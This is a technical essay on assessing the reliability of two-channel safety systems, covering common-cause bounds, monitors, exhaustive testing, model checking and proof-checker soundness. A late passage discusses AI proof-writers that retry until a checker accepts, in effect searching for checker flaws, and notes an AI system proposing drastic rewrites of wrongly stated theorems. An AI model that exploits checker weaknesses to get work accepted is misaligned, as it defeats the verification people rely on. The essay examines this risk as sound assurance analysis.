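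A channel's probability of imperfection is never lower than its average pfd and may be much higher, so the method does not produce a smaller number than multiplying pfds. Its advantage is that its product really is an upper limit, which is useful if B is simple enough to have a low probability of imperfection.

A proof that B meets its specification is evidence for a low pB, but it cannot replace perfection in this argument. The derivation needs a property that rules out failure altogether, and B could still fail after such a proof because the specification may be wrong.

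The system may do better over a long life than the bound suggests, for the same reason that a single possibly perfect program may. With pA at 1 in 1,000 and pB at 1 in 100, the bound is 1 in 100,000. A system that actually failed at that rate would have about a 90% chance of surviving 10,000 independent demands, but the two-channel system has at least a 99% chance.

### Faults that both channels share

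In practice the assessor doesn't know pA or pB and has only beliefs about them. If those beliefs are independent, the assessor can multiply the average values of pA and pB, which Littlewood and Rushby write as PA and PB. If the beliefs are positively correlated, that product is too low.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the designers understood the reactor well. If they did, pA is 1 in 10,000 and pB is 1 in 1,000. If they misunderstood it, pA is 1 in 100 and pB is 1 in 10. The average of pA is then about 1 in 900 and the average of pB about 1 in 90, and multiplying these averages gives about 1.2 in 100,000. But the average of pA × pB is about 1 in 10,000, more than eight times as high, because pA and pB are high in the same case.

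Littlewood and Rushby consider two possible sources of such a link and reject one of them, the difficulty of particular demands. If A often fails in tests with low coolant flow, they argue, that is no reason to doubt B's perfection, because a machine-checked proof is equally good for every demand. This argument holds for mistakes in B's code but is less convincing for mistakes in its specification, because a situation that is hard to program may also be hard to specify. Zhao and colleagues accept that seeing A fail may suggest that the whole problem is difficult and so lower an assessor's confidence in B.

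The other source, which Littlewood and Rushby do accept, is a fault common to both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement or a defect in a shared sensor. They ask the assessor to reserve a probability C, the *common-cause doubt*, for faults of this kind. They then assume the worst: if there is such a fault, A is certain to fail and B is certain to be imperfect, so the system fails on every demand. If there is none, they treat the beliefs about the two channels as independent. Adding the two cases gives

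P(system fails) ≤ C × 1 + (1 − C) × PA × PB.

Since 1 − C is slightly less than 1, dropping it makes the result simpler and a little more cautious:

P(system fails) ≤ C + PA × PB.

In their example, C is 1 in 100,000, PA is 1 in 1,000 and PB is 1 in 100. The product of PA and PB is 1 in 100,000, and adding C gives a total of 2 in 100,000. The table shows how the total changes when the channels improve and C stays the same. The third row uses the values from a textbook chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*.

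| Pfd of A (PA) | Probability that B is imperfect (PB) | PA × PB | Total, including C | Share due to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 (no useful second channel) | 100 in 100,000 | 101 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 in 100,000 | 1.1 in 100,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 in 100,000 | 1.001 in 100,000 | 99.9% |

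Adding a simple channel with a 1 in 100 chance of imperfection makes the system's failure probability about fifty times lower. After that, making A ten times better and B a hundred times better only halves the failure probability. To lower it further, engineers have to reduce C by checking the safety requirements and separating whatever the two channels still share.

Littlewood and Rushby took the value of C from the *claim limits* of the British nuclear industry, not from tests or failure records. A claim limit is the smallest failure probability that an assessor will accept for a kind of system, whatever the evidence. They think that 1 in 10 million might be plausible for shared faults alone, because the two channels have little in common and their shared requirements are the few critical ones examined throughout the safety case. They chose a value a hundred times larger so that C would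 also cover any other link between an assessor's beliefs. Nearly all of the answer in the last row of the table therefore comes from a convention.

They see two ways to read this. One is that people should be sceptical of claims far below 1 in 100,000, especially those that depend on a very small C. The other is that the method is too crude for such claims, because it combines real shared faults with mere links between beliefs.

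The method pessimistically assumes that a shared fault defeats the system on every demand. A misread requirement might matter on only one demand in 100, which would cut its contribution to a hundredth of C. Tests of channel A could support that milder assumption, but only if the people who decided what counts as a correct response had not misread the requirement too.

PB also rests on judgment. Rushby's slides on verification and validation, *What Does V&V Actually Achieve?*, show how an assessor might justify a probability of imperfection of about 1 in 10,000 for a formally verified channel. Rushby would divide most of it between the chance that the formal specification or assumptions are wrong and the chance that the analysis left gaps, for instance between a model and the running code. He thinks careful checking could bring each of these to around 1 in 10,000, and the chance that the proof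 tool accepted a false proof to 1 in 100,000 or less. Taken literally, the three add up to about 2 in 10,000, twice the target. He leaves out wrong safety requirements, which would have to be included in C.

### Multiplying the claims and adding the doubts

An assessor may not want to use C to account for every possible link between the beliefs. *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) gives a rule that needs no assumption about how the beliefs are linked. Littlewood and Rushby summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If the assessor is 95% confident that A's pfd is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 1 in 10,000, they can be at least 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 1 in 100 million.

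If both claims are true, the system's pfd is below the product of the two claimed values. The combined claim can therefore be wrong only if at least one of the separate claims is wrong. The chance of that is at most 5% + 10% = 15%, however closely the two doubts are connected.

The expected pfd could be as high as about 5%, or 1 in 20, which is five million times the 1 in 100 million in the claim, because the rule puts no limit on the pfd in the remaining 15%. In the worst case, whenever the claim about A is wrong, the claim about B is wrong too, A fails on every demand and B is certainly imperfect. That can happen with a probability of 5%, the smaller of the two doubts. In the other 10%, only the claim about B is wrong, and A still keeps the pfd below 1 in 10,000, which adds little to the expected pfd.

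Both figures are correct. The 85% statement is useful in a safety case that carries confidence levels through to its conclusion. An assessor who must state the chance that the system fails on the next demand needs the expected value, which depends far more on the doubts than on the claims.

The expected pfd falls greatly if the assessor can rule out the worst possibilities. Littlewood and Povyakalo consider an assessor who is 95% confident that A's pfd is below 1 in 100,000 and 95% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 1 in 100. Those beliefs alone again allow an expected pfd of about 5%. If the assessor is also certain that A's pfd is below 1 in 1,000 and B's probability of imperfection is below 1 in 10, their formula gives about 5 in a million. (They print 1 in 100,000, apparently because of an arithmetic slip, and Zhao and colleagues get 5.2 in a million for almost the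 same case.) The improvement depends entirely on that certainty, which a misunderstood requirement could make unjustified.

The same paper shows that it is safe to multiply the channel figures if the assessor first adds one standard deviation, a measure of how widely their beliefs are spread, to the average for each channel. For the assessor who feared that the designers had misunderstood the reactor, this gives about 1.6 in 10,000, safely above the correct 1 in 10,000. If the standard deviation for each channel is four times its average, the result is 25 times the simple product. Engineers who multiply pessimistic figures could use this rule to check their margin, but only if the second figure is a probability of imperfection rather than another pfd.

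### False alarms

In a one-out-of-two system, either channel can shut down a healthy reactor by itself, so a second channel that reduces missed demands may cause more false alarms and cannot prevent any.

B's probability of imperfection for false alarms is separate from its probability of imperfection for missed demands. A program that keeps the reactor shut down permanently never misses a demand, and is perfect in that respect, but nobody would install it. Littlewood and Rushby limit the extra false alarms by

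false alarms per year due to B ≤ (false alarms per year if B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect in this respect).

Suppose a reactor has one demand a year and the values from their example, C = 1 in 100,000, PA = 1 in 1,000 and PB = 1 in 100. If we treat these limits as estimates, channel B prevents about one dangerous failure every 1,000 years. If B also has a 1 in 100 chance of a fault that would cause one needless shutdown a year, it adds an average of ten needless shutdowns over the same period. The second channel is worth having if a dangerous failure does more harm than about ten needless shutdowns, which it plainly does at a nuclear plant. It might not be worth having where stopping is itself dangerous.

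### Monitors

An aircraft in flight cannot shut down as a reactor can, so designers use a monitored architecture. When the simple monitor raises an alarm about the complex operational channel, a backup takes over that channel's function.

The operational channel runs continuously, so its failures have a rate per hour. By nearly the same proof as before, Littlewood and Rushby show that

undetected dangerous failures per hour ≤ M₁ + FA × PB₁.

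Here FA is the rate at which the operational channel violates the safety condition, PB₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting this, and M₁ is the rate of failures due to anything the two channels share, such as a sensor. If the operational channel fails once in 100,000 hours and the monitor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect, the product of these two figures meets the aviation target of one in a billion per hour. Rushby suggests that this may justify aircraft guidelines that accept a less rigorously developed operational channel if its monitor is developed to the highest level.

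The formula has M₁ in place of C. Littlewood and Rushby argue that the monitor checks a condition taken directly from the safety case, while the operational channel follows detailed software requirements, so the two are less likely to share a mistake. M₁ then covers only shared equipment, which good design can make very reliable. But replacing C with M₁ does not remove the doubt that the safety case itself may contain a mistake, which would make the monitor check the wrong condition.

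False alarms matter more here, because the monitor can disable a working system. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor was checking the data on one of the aircraft's electronic data links, and its designers had assumed that any roll faster than 40 degrees a second must be a data error. The stalled aircraft was rolling that fast, so the monitor treated the link as failed and triggered a reset, which blanked the displays.

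The monitor did what its designers had specified, so a proof of its code would not have helped. They had it check for implausible data, which was a poor sign of the event they cared about, a broken link. Littlewood and Rushby call the match between the checked condition and the event "fidelity" and argue that assessors should measure it as a reliability, because it may be good on some occasions and bad on others. If the condition misses one in 100 of the operational channel's dangerous failures, even a perfectly programmed monitor that checks only this condition cannot make the system more than 100 times safer.

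The required strength of the claim about false alarms depends on what the alarm does. If it only sends pilots to a checklist, a modest claim is enough. If it automatically disables something important, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the monitor's probability of imperfection may have to be as low as 1 in a million. If tests show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise a false alarm, about 1 in 1,000 can be enough. Designers can also let the main system overrule the monitor, but this creates a new link between the two, and such a link suppressed a low-fuel warning on an Airbus A340 in 2005.

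### A channel that might fail very rarely

Perfection is a strict standard. A program that would fail once in a billion demands is imperfect, although a plant with two demands a year would almost certainly never notice. Zhao and colleagues therefore call a channel *quasi-perfect* if its pfd is no higher than some very small number ε. If pB now stands for the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, their bound is

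P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB.

The first term covers the case where B is quasi-perfect. The system cannot fail more often than B does, and B fails on at most a fraction ε of demands. This term includes no benefit from channel A, because B's rare failures might all occur on demands where A fails too. The second term is the old bound, which covers the case where B falls short of the standard. Setting ε to zero gives the original result.

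The choice of ε needs care because the bound on the system's pfd includes almost all of it. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a reactor protection channel that faces two demands a year for 50 years. For a 99% chance of no failure in those 100 demands, ε can be as high as about 1 in 10,000. But with that value, the assessor could not show a system pfd much better than 1 in 10,000, no matter how good channel A was. That bound is five times worse than the 2 in 100,000 of the original example. Stronger claims need a much smaller ε, and Zhao and colleagues use 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million in their examples.

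The idea of quasi-perfection was introduced to make better use of failure-free tests. An assessor who has said little about how unreliable an imperfect program might be cannot distinguish a perfect program from one with a tiny probability of failure on demand (pfd), since both would pass every test. After a certain point, further successful tests therefore stop raising the probability of perfection. They can still raise the probability of quasi-perfection, which covers both cases.

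One comparison starts from low trust in channel B, with a probability of perfection of at least 22%, and sets ε at 1 in a million. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit is 76% on the probability that B is not perfect and 74% on the probability that it is not quasi-perfect. After 10 million, the first limit is still 76%, but the second is about 1 in 7,000. If channel A has a pfd of 1 in 10,000, the limit on the system's pfd is then about 76 in a million using perfection and 1 in a million using quasi-perfection, at a confidence of at least 85%.

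The new method helps most where direct testing would already have been enough. Ten million tests at one a minute would take 19 years. By the simple test-count formula, they would also show with 99% confidence that channel B alone had a pfd below about 1 in 2 million, and the whole system can be no worse than B. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that confidence grows only modestly for realistic numbers of tests, and recommend calculating both limits and using the better one.

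### Does one program have a probability of imperfection?

The proof treats channel B as drawn from an imaginary population of programs, although the plant contains only one. Zhao and colleagues extend this thought experiment to testing. When B passes a series of tests, they imagine running every program in the population on the same tests and removing those that fail. The probability of imperfection then refers to the remaining programs.

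Records of earlier systems would make this population less hypothetical, and *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes using operating experience from similar systems for this purpose. But few organisations have long enough records. An assessor would need 98 earlier successes and no failures to reach 99% by the formula that gave an 11 in 12 chance of success after ten successful programs. Even then, the assessor would be counting a program as perfect merely because nobody had yet seen it fail.

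Another option is to drop the population and treat PB as a degree of belief about this one program. The proof must then assume instead that learning of a fault in B would not change the assessor's opinion of A. A misunderstood requirement could easily make that false, so the assessor has to set aside a probability, C, for such faults before multiplying PA by PB. The formula is still C + PA × PB, but it depends even more obviously on whether the assessor has made C large enough.

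A reviewer of Zhao and colleagues' paper doubted that assessors would supply such numbers. The reviewer argued that assessors who could face legal consequences for a wrong judgment, and who already refuse to describe their full range of beliefs, have little reason to offer two or three points from it. Zhao and colleagues reply that their method requires much less from assessors than a full description does, and that its results are always conservative if the inputs are right. They accept that some assessors will be unable to give even these few numbers, and say that the honest course is then to make no claim by this method.

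## What exhaustive testing and proof cover, and what they leave out

An assessor who uses the two-channel argument must estimate the probability that the simple channel contains a dangerous fault. To justify a low estimate, engineers can run the program on every possible case, search every state of a model of it, or prove mathematically that it meets its specification. All three methods can be illustrated with a small program that reads three temperature sensors and trips the reactor (shuts it down) if at least two read above 330 degrees. Because the program requires two high readings, a single broken sensor can neither cause a trip nor prevent one.

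### Running every case

Suppose each sensor sends a whole number from 0 to 1,023, which takes ten bits. The three sensors can send 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion. A test rig that tries a million a second can test them all in about 18 minutes. Each extra bit of input or program memory doubles the time.

| What varies | Bits | Time at a million tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| Three 10-bit sensors | 30 | 18 minutes |
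| One 32-bit input | 32 | 72 minutes |
| One 32-bit input and 20 bits of internal state | 52 | 143 years |
| Two 32-bit inputs | 64 | 585,000 years |
| Three 32-bit inputs | 96 | 2.5 million billion years |

More computers help only when exhaustive testing is already close to feasible. A thousand of them would cut the 143 years to 52 days, but testing every combination of two 32-bit inputs would still take 585 years.

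A complete run tries every case, so how often each demand occurs in real use no longer matters. Because the run uses the compiled program on a real processor, it will also expose any compiler mistake that changes an answer. However, the tester has to assume that nothing outside the counted bits affects the result.

Engineers have tested some mathematical functions on every possible input. The common 32-bit format for fractions has about 4.3 billion values, few enough to try them all. Gladman, Innocente and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision*, compared 13 software libraries this way on functions with one input, such as sine and logarithm. The largest error they recorded for each function is therefore the largest there is. For functions with two inputs, they could only search for bad cases, so a worse one may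 exist. Raising one number to the power of another, for example, has about 2⁶¹ pairs of positive inputs with a result in range, and testing them all at a million a second would take 73,000 years.

Such runs have found many errors. *RLIBM-32* (2021) reports that several functions in glibc, the standard library on most Linux systems, did not return the available number nearest the exact result for several million inputs. Dawson's *There's Only Four Billion Floats—So Test Them All!* (2014) reports that a published function for rounding up to a whole number gave wrong answers for many inputs, including 1.

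Testing every input can still miss errors when the result also depends on internal state. Part of that state is a processor setting that determines whether calculations round to the nearest number, up, down or towards zero. Gladman and colleagues kept it at rounding to nearest in their main run, and the hyperbolic tangent function in AMD's library gave the right result for every 32-bit input. With rounding towards zero, the same function returns exactly 1 for an input of about 9.01, when it should return the largest representable number below 1.

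*RLibm-MultiRound* (2025) describes a run that covered all four settings. At a million tests a second, that would take about five hours per function instead of 72 minutes. An older version of the same library gave wrong results for about 100 inputs when its protection against changes of setting was switched off. Even if all of those inputs belonged to one function in one setting, 4,603 randomly chosen inputs would have had only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of including any of them.

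The tester also needs four billion correct answers, which a second program has to supply. Gladman and colleagues used GNU MPFR, a library that calculates with as many digits as the user asks for. *RLibm-MultiRound* used MPFR both to construct its functions and to check them, so an MPFR error for some input would enter the function and then pass the check. Gladman and colleagues' comparison is better protected against such errors, because other people wrote most of the libraries tested and would have had to make the same mistake for it to go unnoticed.

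Testing every input removes sampling error, but doubts remain, mostly about whether the expected answers are right and whether the tester failed to vary anything. The expected answers for a sine function come from a definition that everybody accepts, but there is no such definition of correct behaviour for a reactor protection system. If testers compare the system's answers with those of a second team's reference program, both programs may reflect the same misreading of the requirements, and a billion matching answers would not reveal it.

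### Searching every state of a model

The trip rule has no memory, so one run of each combination is enough. But to ignore electrical noise, designers may require at least two sensors to read high in three successive readings before the program trips the reactor. The program must now count readings, and a programmer might mistakenly restart the count whenever a different pair of sensors reads high, a fault that no test of a single reading can reveal. If A and B read high, then B and C, then A and B again, the count never gets past one and the reactor does not trip.

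Model checking can find it. Engineers describe the program as a set of states and the steps between them. Here they can replace each temperature with "high" or "low", which leaves eight possible readings. The program remembers the last reading and its count (0 to 3). The tool also keeps its own tally, from 0 to 3, of successive readings that really had two sensors high. That makes at most 8 × 4 × 4 = 128 states, each with eight possible next readings, or at most 1,024 steps.

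The tool begins in the starting state, finds every state that can come next, and repeats this from each new state until there are no more to find. In each state it checks whether its own tally has reached three without a trip. If so, it prints the sequence of readings that led there, so the programmer can see what to repair. If the repaired model passes, the result covers histories of any length, because longer histories only return to states the tool has already examined. Many rules for filtering text can also be translated into finite-state machines.

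The number of states can double with each bit of memory, so twenty bits allow about a million states and forty allow about a trillion. When parts run side by side, their state counts multiply, so two parts with 1,000 states each can be in a million combinations. Some tools can handle far larger models by describing whole sets of states with a formula. Others search only a fixed number of steps, so finding no errors may not rule out errors in longer runs.

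Simplifying the inputs saves even more work. For a program with one 32-bit temperature and 20 bits of state, replacing the temperature with "high" or "low" cuts the search from 143 years to about two seconds. But this is valid only if the program does nothing with the temperature except compare it with the limit. If the program also averages successive temperatures, it can behave in ways that the simplified model does not include, and the search will miss them.

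### Proving the trip rule

Let a, b and c be the three temperatures. The original program, without the noise filter, calculates

trip = (a > 330 and b > 330) or (a > 330 and c > 330) or (b > 330 and c > 330).

The specification requires a trip exactly when at least two of the three temperatures exceed 330. The proof has two halves. If at least two temperatures exceed 330, the bracket containing any two of them is true, so the program trips. Conversely, if the program trips, at least one bracket is true, and each bracket contains two different sensors, so at least two temperatures exceed 330.

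This argument holds for any limit on the size of the numbers. It covers three 10-bit inputs as well as three 32-bit inputs, which would take millions of billions of years to test exhaustively.

For longer programs, engineers use a *proof assistant*, software for writing out a proof step by step. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that a carefully written core, the *kernel*, checks each step against the rules of the logic. The rest of the software may help construct proofs, but nobody has to trust it, because the kernel should reject any wrong step.

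The work needed to prove a program correct grows with the length and complexity of the program and its specification, not with the number of inputs. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler for the programming language C, take eight times as many lines as the compiler. For seL4, the verified core of an operating system, *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work for 8,700 lines of C. At the same rate, a 100-line program would take about 12 person-weeks, and the 100,000 lines of Sizewell B's primary system would take about 230 person-years. The rate may not stay constant, but a large program would clearly take far more work to prove than a small one.

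AI systems are reducing the work that proofs require. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude Code, an AI coding agent, completes many complex proof steps by itself but still needs a human to manage the project. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects verification to become cheap enough to be used on much more software. Cheaper proofs would let engineers verify parts of a system that they now only test, but would not ensure that the engineers had specified the right behavior.

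The trip rule can fail in that way. Suppose a sensor sends 0 when it loses power. If B and C lose power and the coolant then reaches 400 degrees, only A reads high. The program does not trip and the core overheats, yet the program has met its specification. A proof assistant would accept the proof just given, and so would careful readers, because it contains no mistake. The designers should have counted a dead sensor as a vote to trip.

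### Wrong requirements and wrong formal statements

Rushby's 2009 paper describes the ways a verified program can still be dangerous. Rushby begins with wrong requirements, such as the one about dead sensors, and writes that they appear to be the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor algorithm for discarding sudden spikes in sensor data. The noise filter in the trip rule has a similar purpose.

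Rushby leaves mistakes in the requirements out of his estimate, because a simple backup channel takes its requirements directly from the safety case, and a mistake there would cast doubt on the whole plant's certification as well as on one program. The assessor still has to count this hazard somewhere, for example in the common-cause doubt C.

Engineers can also make mistakes when they turn the requirements into formal statements. For example, the assumptions may contradict each other. If one page of a specification assumes that no sensor ever reads above 300 and another assumes that one will read 350 in an accident, any conclusion can be proved from them, including that a program that never trips is safe. Engineers can rule out such contradictions by finding one situation in which all the assumptions are true.

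Rushby thinks the statements are more often consistent but wrong. He reports that researchers applied automated analysis to a number of specifications in Z, a formal notation, and found flaws in most of them. Some of these specifications had industrial significance. Other people also found flaws in some of Rushby's own specifications, but none of these flaws invalidated a theorem he had claimed.

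In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) redefined the plus sign to mean multiplication in Lean, a widely used proof assistant, and then proved that 1 + 0 = 0. The standard checks correctly accepted the proof, because 1 × 0 is 0. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) mentions a less deliberate case, in which a definition turned out to contain only the zero function.

Rushby's remedy is to "challenge" a specification by trying to prove other things that should follow from it. For the trip rule, an engineer might first prove that raising a temperature never cancels a trip, then try to prove that the reactor still trips on overheating when two sensors have no power. The second proof fails, which exposes the missing requirement. Engineers can also run some specifications like programs to see how they behave. But people have to think of the challenges, and those who forgot about dead sensors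 when they wrote the specification may forget them again.

Machine-written proofs have not removed this doubt. *AI4SLT* (2026), an account of a project to formalise statistical theory in Lean, describes three wrongly stated theorems that survived several rounds of an AI system's checks on its own work. Each time, the AI system left the proof unfinished and proposed increasingly drastic rewrites until a person found a counterexample to the statement. The paper recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and that they treat a proof that stays stuck as a reason to doubt the statement.

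This review is at least manageable. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* points out that a statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof. For a program like the trip rule, one person can read the statement and all its definitions in a few minutes.

### From the proved model to the running machine

Rushby's next hazard is that the analysis may have gaps. Engineers may use several tools that interpret the same notation differently, or translate a design into code by hand. The most significant gap is usually between the most detailed description they analysed and the code they build the program from.

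The trip rule shows how small such a gap can be. The proof treats temperatures as ordinary numbers. If the code stores them as floating-point numbers, a faulty sensor circuit may produce the value "not a number", and under the standard rules of computer arithmetic, any "greater than" comparison with this value is false. Two such circuits would prevent a trip at any temperature, and the proof does not cover this case.

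Lean itself has had a mismatch between its kernel and its compiled code. Irving (2025) posted a short definition that the kernel evaluated to 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 and the compiled code evaluated to 1. He could combine the two results into a proof of a contradiction because Lean has a proof method that trusts compiled code. A developer posted a fix within hours. A safety program that relied on that operation would have run with a different number from the one in its proof.

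*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes CompCert as a realistic optimizing compiler that its developers proved correct. A proof about a program's C code therefore also applies to the assembly code that CompCert produces. Engineers still have to trust the tools that turn assembly code into a loaded program, and the processor that runs it. In 2009 Rushby wrote that research projects had verified whole stacks of software and hardware, but that most applications had to rely on wide use of their platform and on tests of their own configuration. He recommended thorough testing on the real machine even after a full proof, with test cases generated from the specification.

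If a program is very small, a rig can test every possible input on the final hardware. For the 10-bit trip rule, it can run all 1.07 billion input combinations and compare each answer with the formal specification. This would catch a compiler mistake that affected any of those answers, and the proof would catch a fault in the rig's logic. Neither would catch the missing rule about dead sensors, because both would use the specification that omits it.

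Timing needs a separate analysis because the proof establishes what the program calculates but not when it finishes. A trip that comes after two seconds is a dangerous failure if the reactor needed one within half a second. Exhaustive testing can time every input, but the running time may also depend on what the processor did just before. Avoiding interrupts and variable-length loops makes it easier for designers to work out the longest possible running time from the code.

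Hardware can also break or misbehave after every test has passed. For example, if a trip limit of 330 is stored in ten bits and radiation flips the highest bit, the limit becomes 842 and the program will not trip the reactor when the core overheats. Designers can store two copies of the limit and trip the reactor if the copies differ, or use error-correcting memory. But self-tests of this kind helped make Sizewell B's primary system so large. The remaining hardware risk sets a minimum for the whole channel's probability of failure on demand (pfd). If the electronics fail on one demand in 100,000, even perfect software cannot bring the channel's pfd below that.

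Gladman and colleagues warn that the same compiled program may give different results on Intel and AMD processors, even undamaged ones, because the two carry out certain instructions differently. Some libraries also choose different code at run time depending on the processor. An exhaustive test on one machine may therefore not cover a machine installed ten years later.

Changes to the program are easier to deal with. Engineers can repeat an 18-minute run after every edit, and a computer can recheck an old proof against new code. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions* (Zimmermann, 2026) announced a new edition of the 13-library comparison, with more functions correctly rounded. Changes outside the program are more dangerous because they do not prompt anyone to repeat the analysis. If a plant replaces sensors that send 1,023 when they lose power with sensors that send 0, the program and its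 proof stay the same, but two unpowered sensors now prevent a trip instead of causing one.

### Can the checker be wrong?

The last of Rushby's hazards is a verification tool that accepts a false proof. This is the hazard that worries him least, though newcomers tend to worry about it most. Designers can reduce the risk by keeping the tool's kernel tiny. The kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, has about 400 lines and has been proved sound using a stronger version of HOL Light. Designers can also have the tool write a log of its proof for a separate checker to verify. Rushby wrote in 2009 that all the major systems had contained flaws, but that he knew of no false claim that had "escaped" into wider use.

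This looked less reassuring in the summer of 2026, when Lean's developers repaired several faults that allowed its kernel to accept a proof of False, a statement from which every other statement follows. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) defines such a fault as a *soundness* bug and distinguishes it from a contradiction in the user's own assumptions. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found one such bug in July with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. An attacker could use it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs was safe.

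Six days later, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced a fix for a bug that did defeat the recommended procedure. Someone had used the bug in a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* adds that the false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a checker that another developer had written independently in a different programming language. The proof exploited unrelated bugs in the two checkers.

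In August, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) listed further repairs. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda had accepted the same bogus proof. Other faults were outside the logic, in Lean's memory management and an arithmetic library it used. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) then showed that Lean 4.33.1 marked an absurdly short proof of the theorem as correct. The cause was a function for splitting text, not the kernel.

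These cases do not mean that an ordinary proof of the trip rule is likely to be wrong, because the exploits needed unusual constructions that an honest engineer would hardly write by accident. None of these sources reports that anyone relied on a false theorem in a safety system. The danger is greater when an AI system writes the proof, because a system that keeps trying until a checker accepts its work is also searching for faults in the checker, even if nobody intended it to. Kleppmann argued in December 2025 that it does not matter if such a system produces nonsense, because the checker will reject it and make the system try again. He considered it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past the checker, but false proofs had passed within eight months of his article.

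A second checker helps, but an assessor can't simply multiply the two checkers' failure probabilities because, like two channels, they may not fail independently. The Collatz proof passed both checkers because it exploited a weakness in each. For a machine-written proof, an assessor should therefore want several up-to-date checkers, run separately from any code that came with the proof. For the trip rule, a simpler safeguard is to check all eight combinations of "high" and "low" by hand.

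A proof also depends on the logic behind the checker. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) argues that a proof of safety replaces the unproved assumption that a particular program is safe with the unproved assumption that the logic is consistent. The exchange is worthwhile because every proof in the same logic shares the second assumption, and mathematicians have studied it for a century. But nobody has proved that Lean's current kernel implements its logic correctly.

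### What the doubts add up to

The table lists Rushby's figures for a verified channel alongside ways of reducing each doubt. The channel's target was a probability of imperfection of about 1 in 10,000.

| Source of doubt | Rushby's figure | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong requirements | none given | Review of the whole safety case |
| Wrong formal statements | 1 in 10,000 | Challenges, running the specification |
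| Gaps in the analysis | 1 in 10,000 | Testing on the real machine, verified compilers |
| Unsound tools | 1 in 100,000 | Small kernels, several checkers |
| Sum | 2.1 in 10,000 | |

The sum is a valid upper limit even if the doubts are linked. It exceeds the target, but Rushby meant his figures only as orders of magnitude. Hardware faults need a separate allowance.

All of these numbers are judgements. Rushby first says that he cannot suggest specific contributions, and he ranks the hazards from personal experience. In his conclusion, he says what he believes an assessor could plausibly assign. Records alone could support the figure of 1 in 10,000 for wrong formal statements, with 95% confidence, only if about 30,000 comparable specifications had all turned out to be right, and nobody has such a collection.

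The ranking of the doubts matters more than the exact figures. If the doubt about formal statements is really 1 in 100, the total is about 1 in 100 however good the tools are. Even if an assessor responded to the lessons of 2026 by making the doubt about tools ten times larger, at 1 in 10,000, the total for a small program with an honest, readable proof would rise only from 2.1 to 3 in 10,000. For a long machine-written proof that nobody has read, 1 in 10,000 might be too low.

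Errors in these figures do limited harm when the program backs up a complex channel with a pfd of 1 in 10,000. A probability of imperfection of 2.1 in 10,000 then adds about 2 in 100 million to the system's failure probability, and one of 1 in 100 adds about 1 in a million. Both are well below the 1 in 100,000 that Littlewood and Rushby reserved for shared faults. A program that works alone has no other channel to reduce the effect of errors, so any mistake in the assessor's judgement about its specification applies in full to the claim that it will never fail.

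## How often small or verified programs turn out to have faults

Rushby's figure of 1 in 10,000 for a wrong formal statement is a judgement. An assessor would have better evidence from examining many programs built like the one in question and using the fraction that contain dangerous faults as the probability of imperfection. The closest available data come from student exercises and programming contests, in which many people write the same small program. There is much less data on software that has been proved correct.

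### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students at two American universities each wrote the same program without consulting one another. The program reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The versions ranged from 327 to 1,004 lines, and each had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran every version on a million random cases and compared its answers with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

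Six of the 27 versions, or 22%, never failed. The worst failed on 9,656 cases, about one in 100. With so few programs in the sample, the true share of programs by similar students that would never fail could be roughly 10% to 40%.

The six versions that passed all million test cases may still contain faults too rare to have appeared. Another version failed only twice, and testers who stopped after 100,000 cases would have had an 82% chance of seeing no failures from it. Knight and Leveson estimate that a million cases correspond to about 20 years of use, so a fault that appears twice would cause a failure about once a decade. The tests would also have missed any mistake common to all 28 programs.

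Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in all, but the number of faults in a program was a poor guide to how often it failed. The version with the most faults had seven and failed 883 times, while the version that failed most often had only three.

Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been about 126 such cases. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round their results. Even the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. In a later analysis of the same programs, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce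 faults of this kind.

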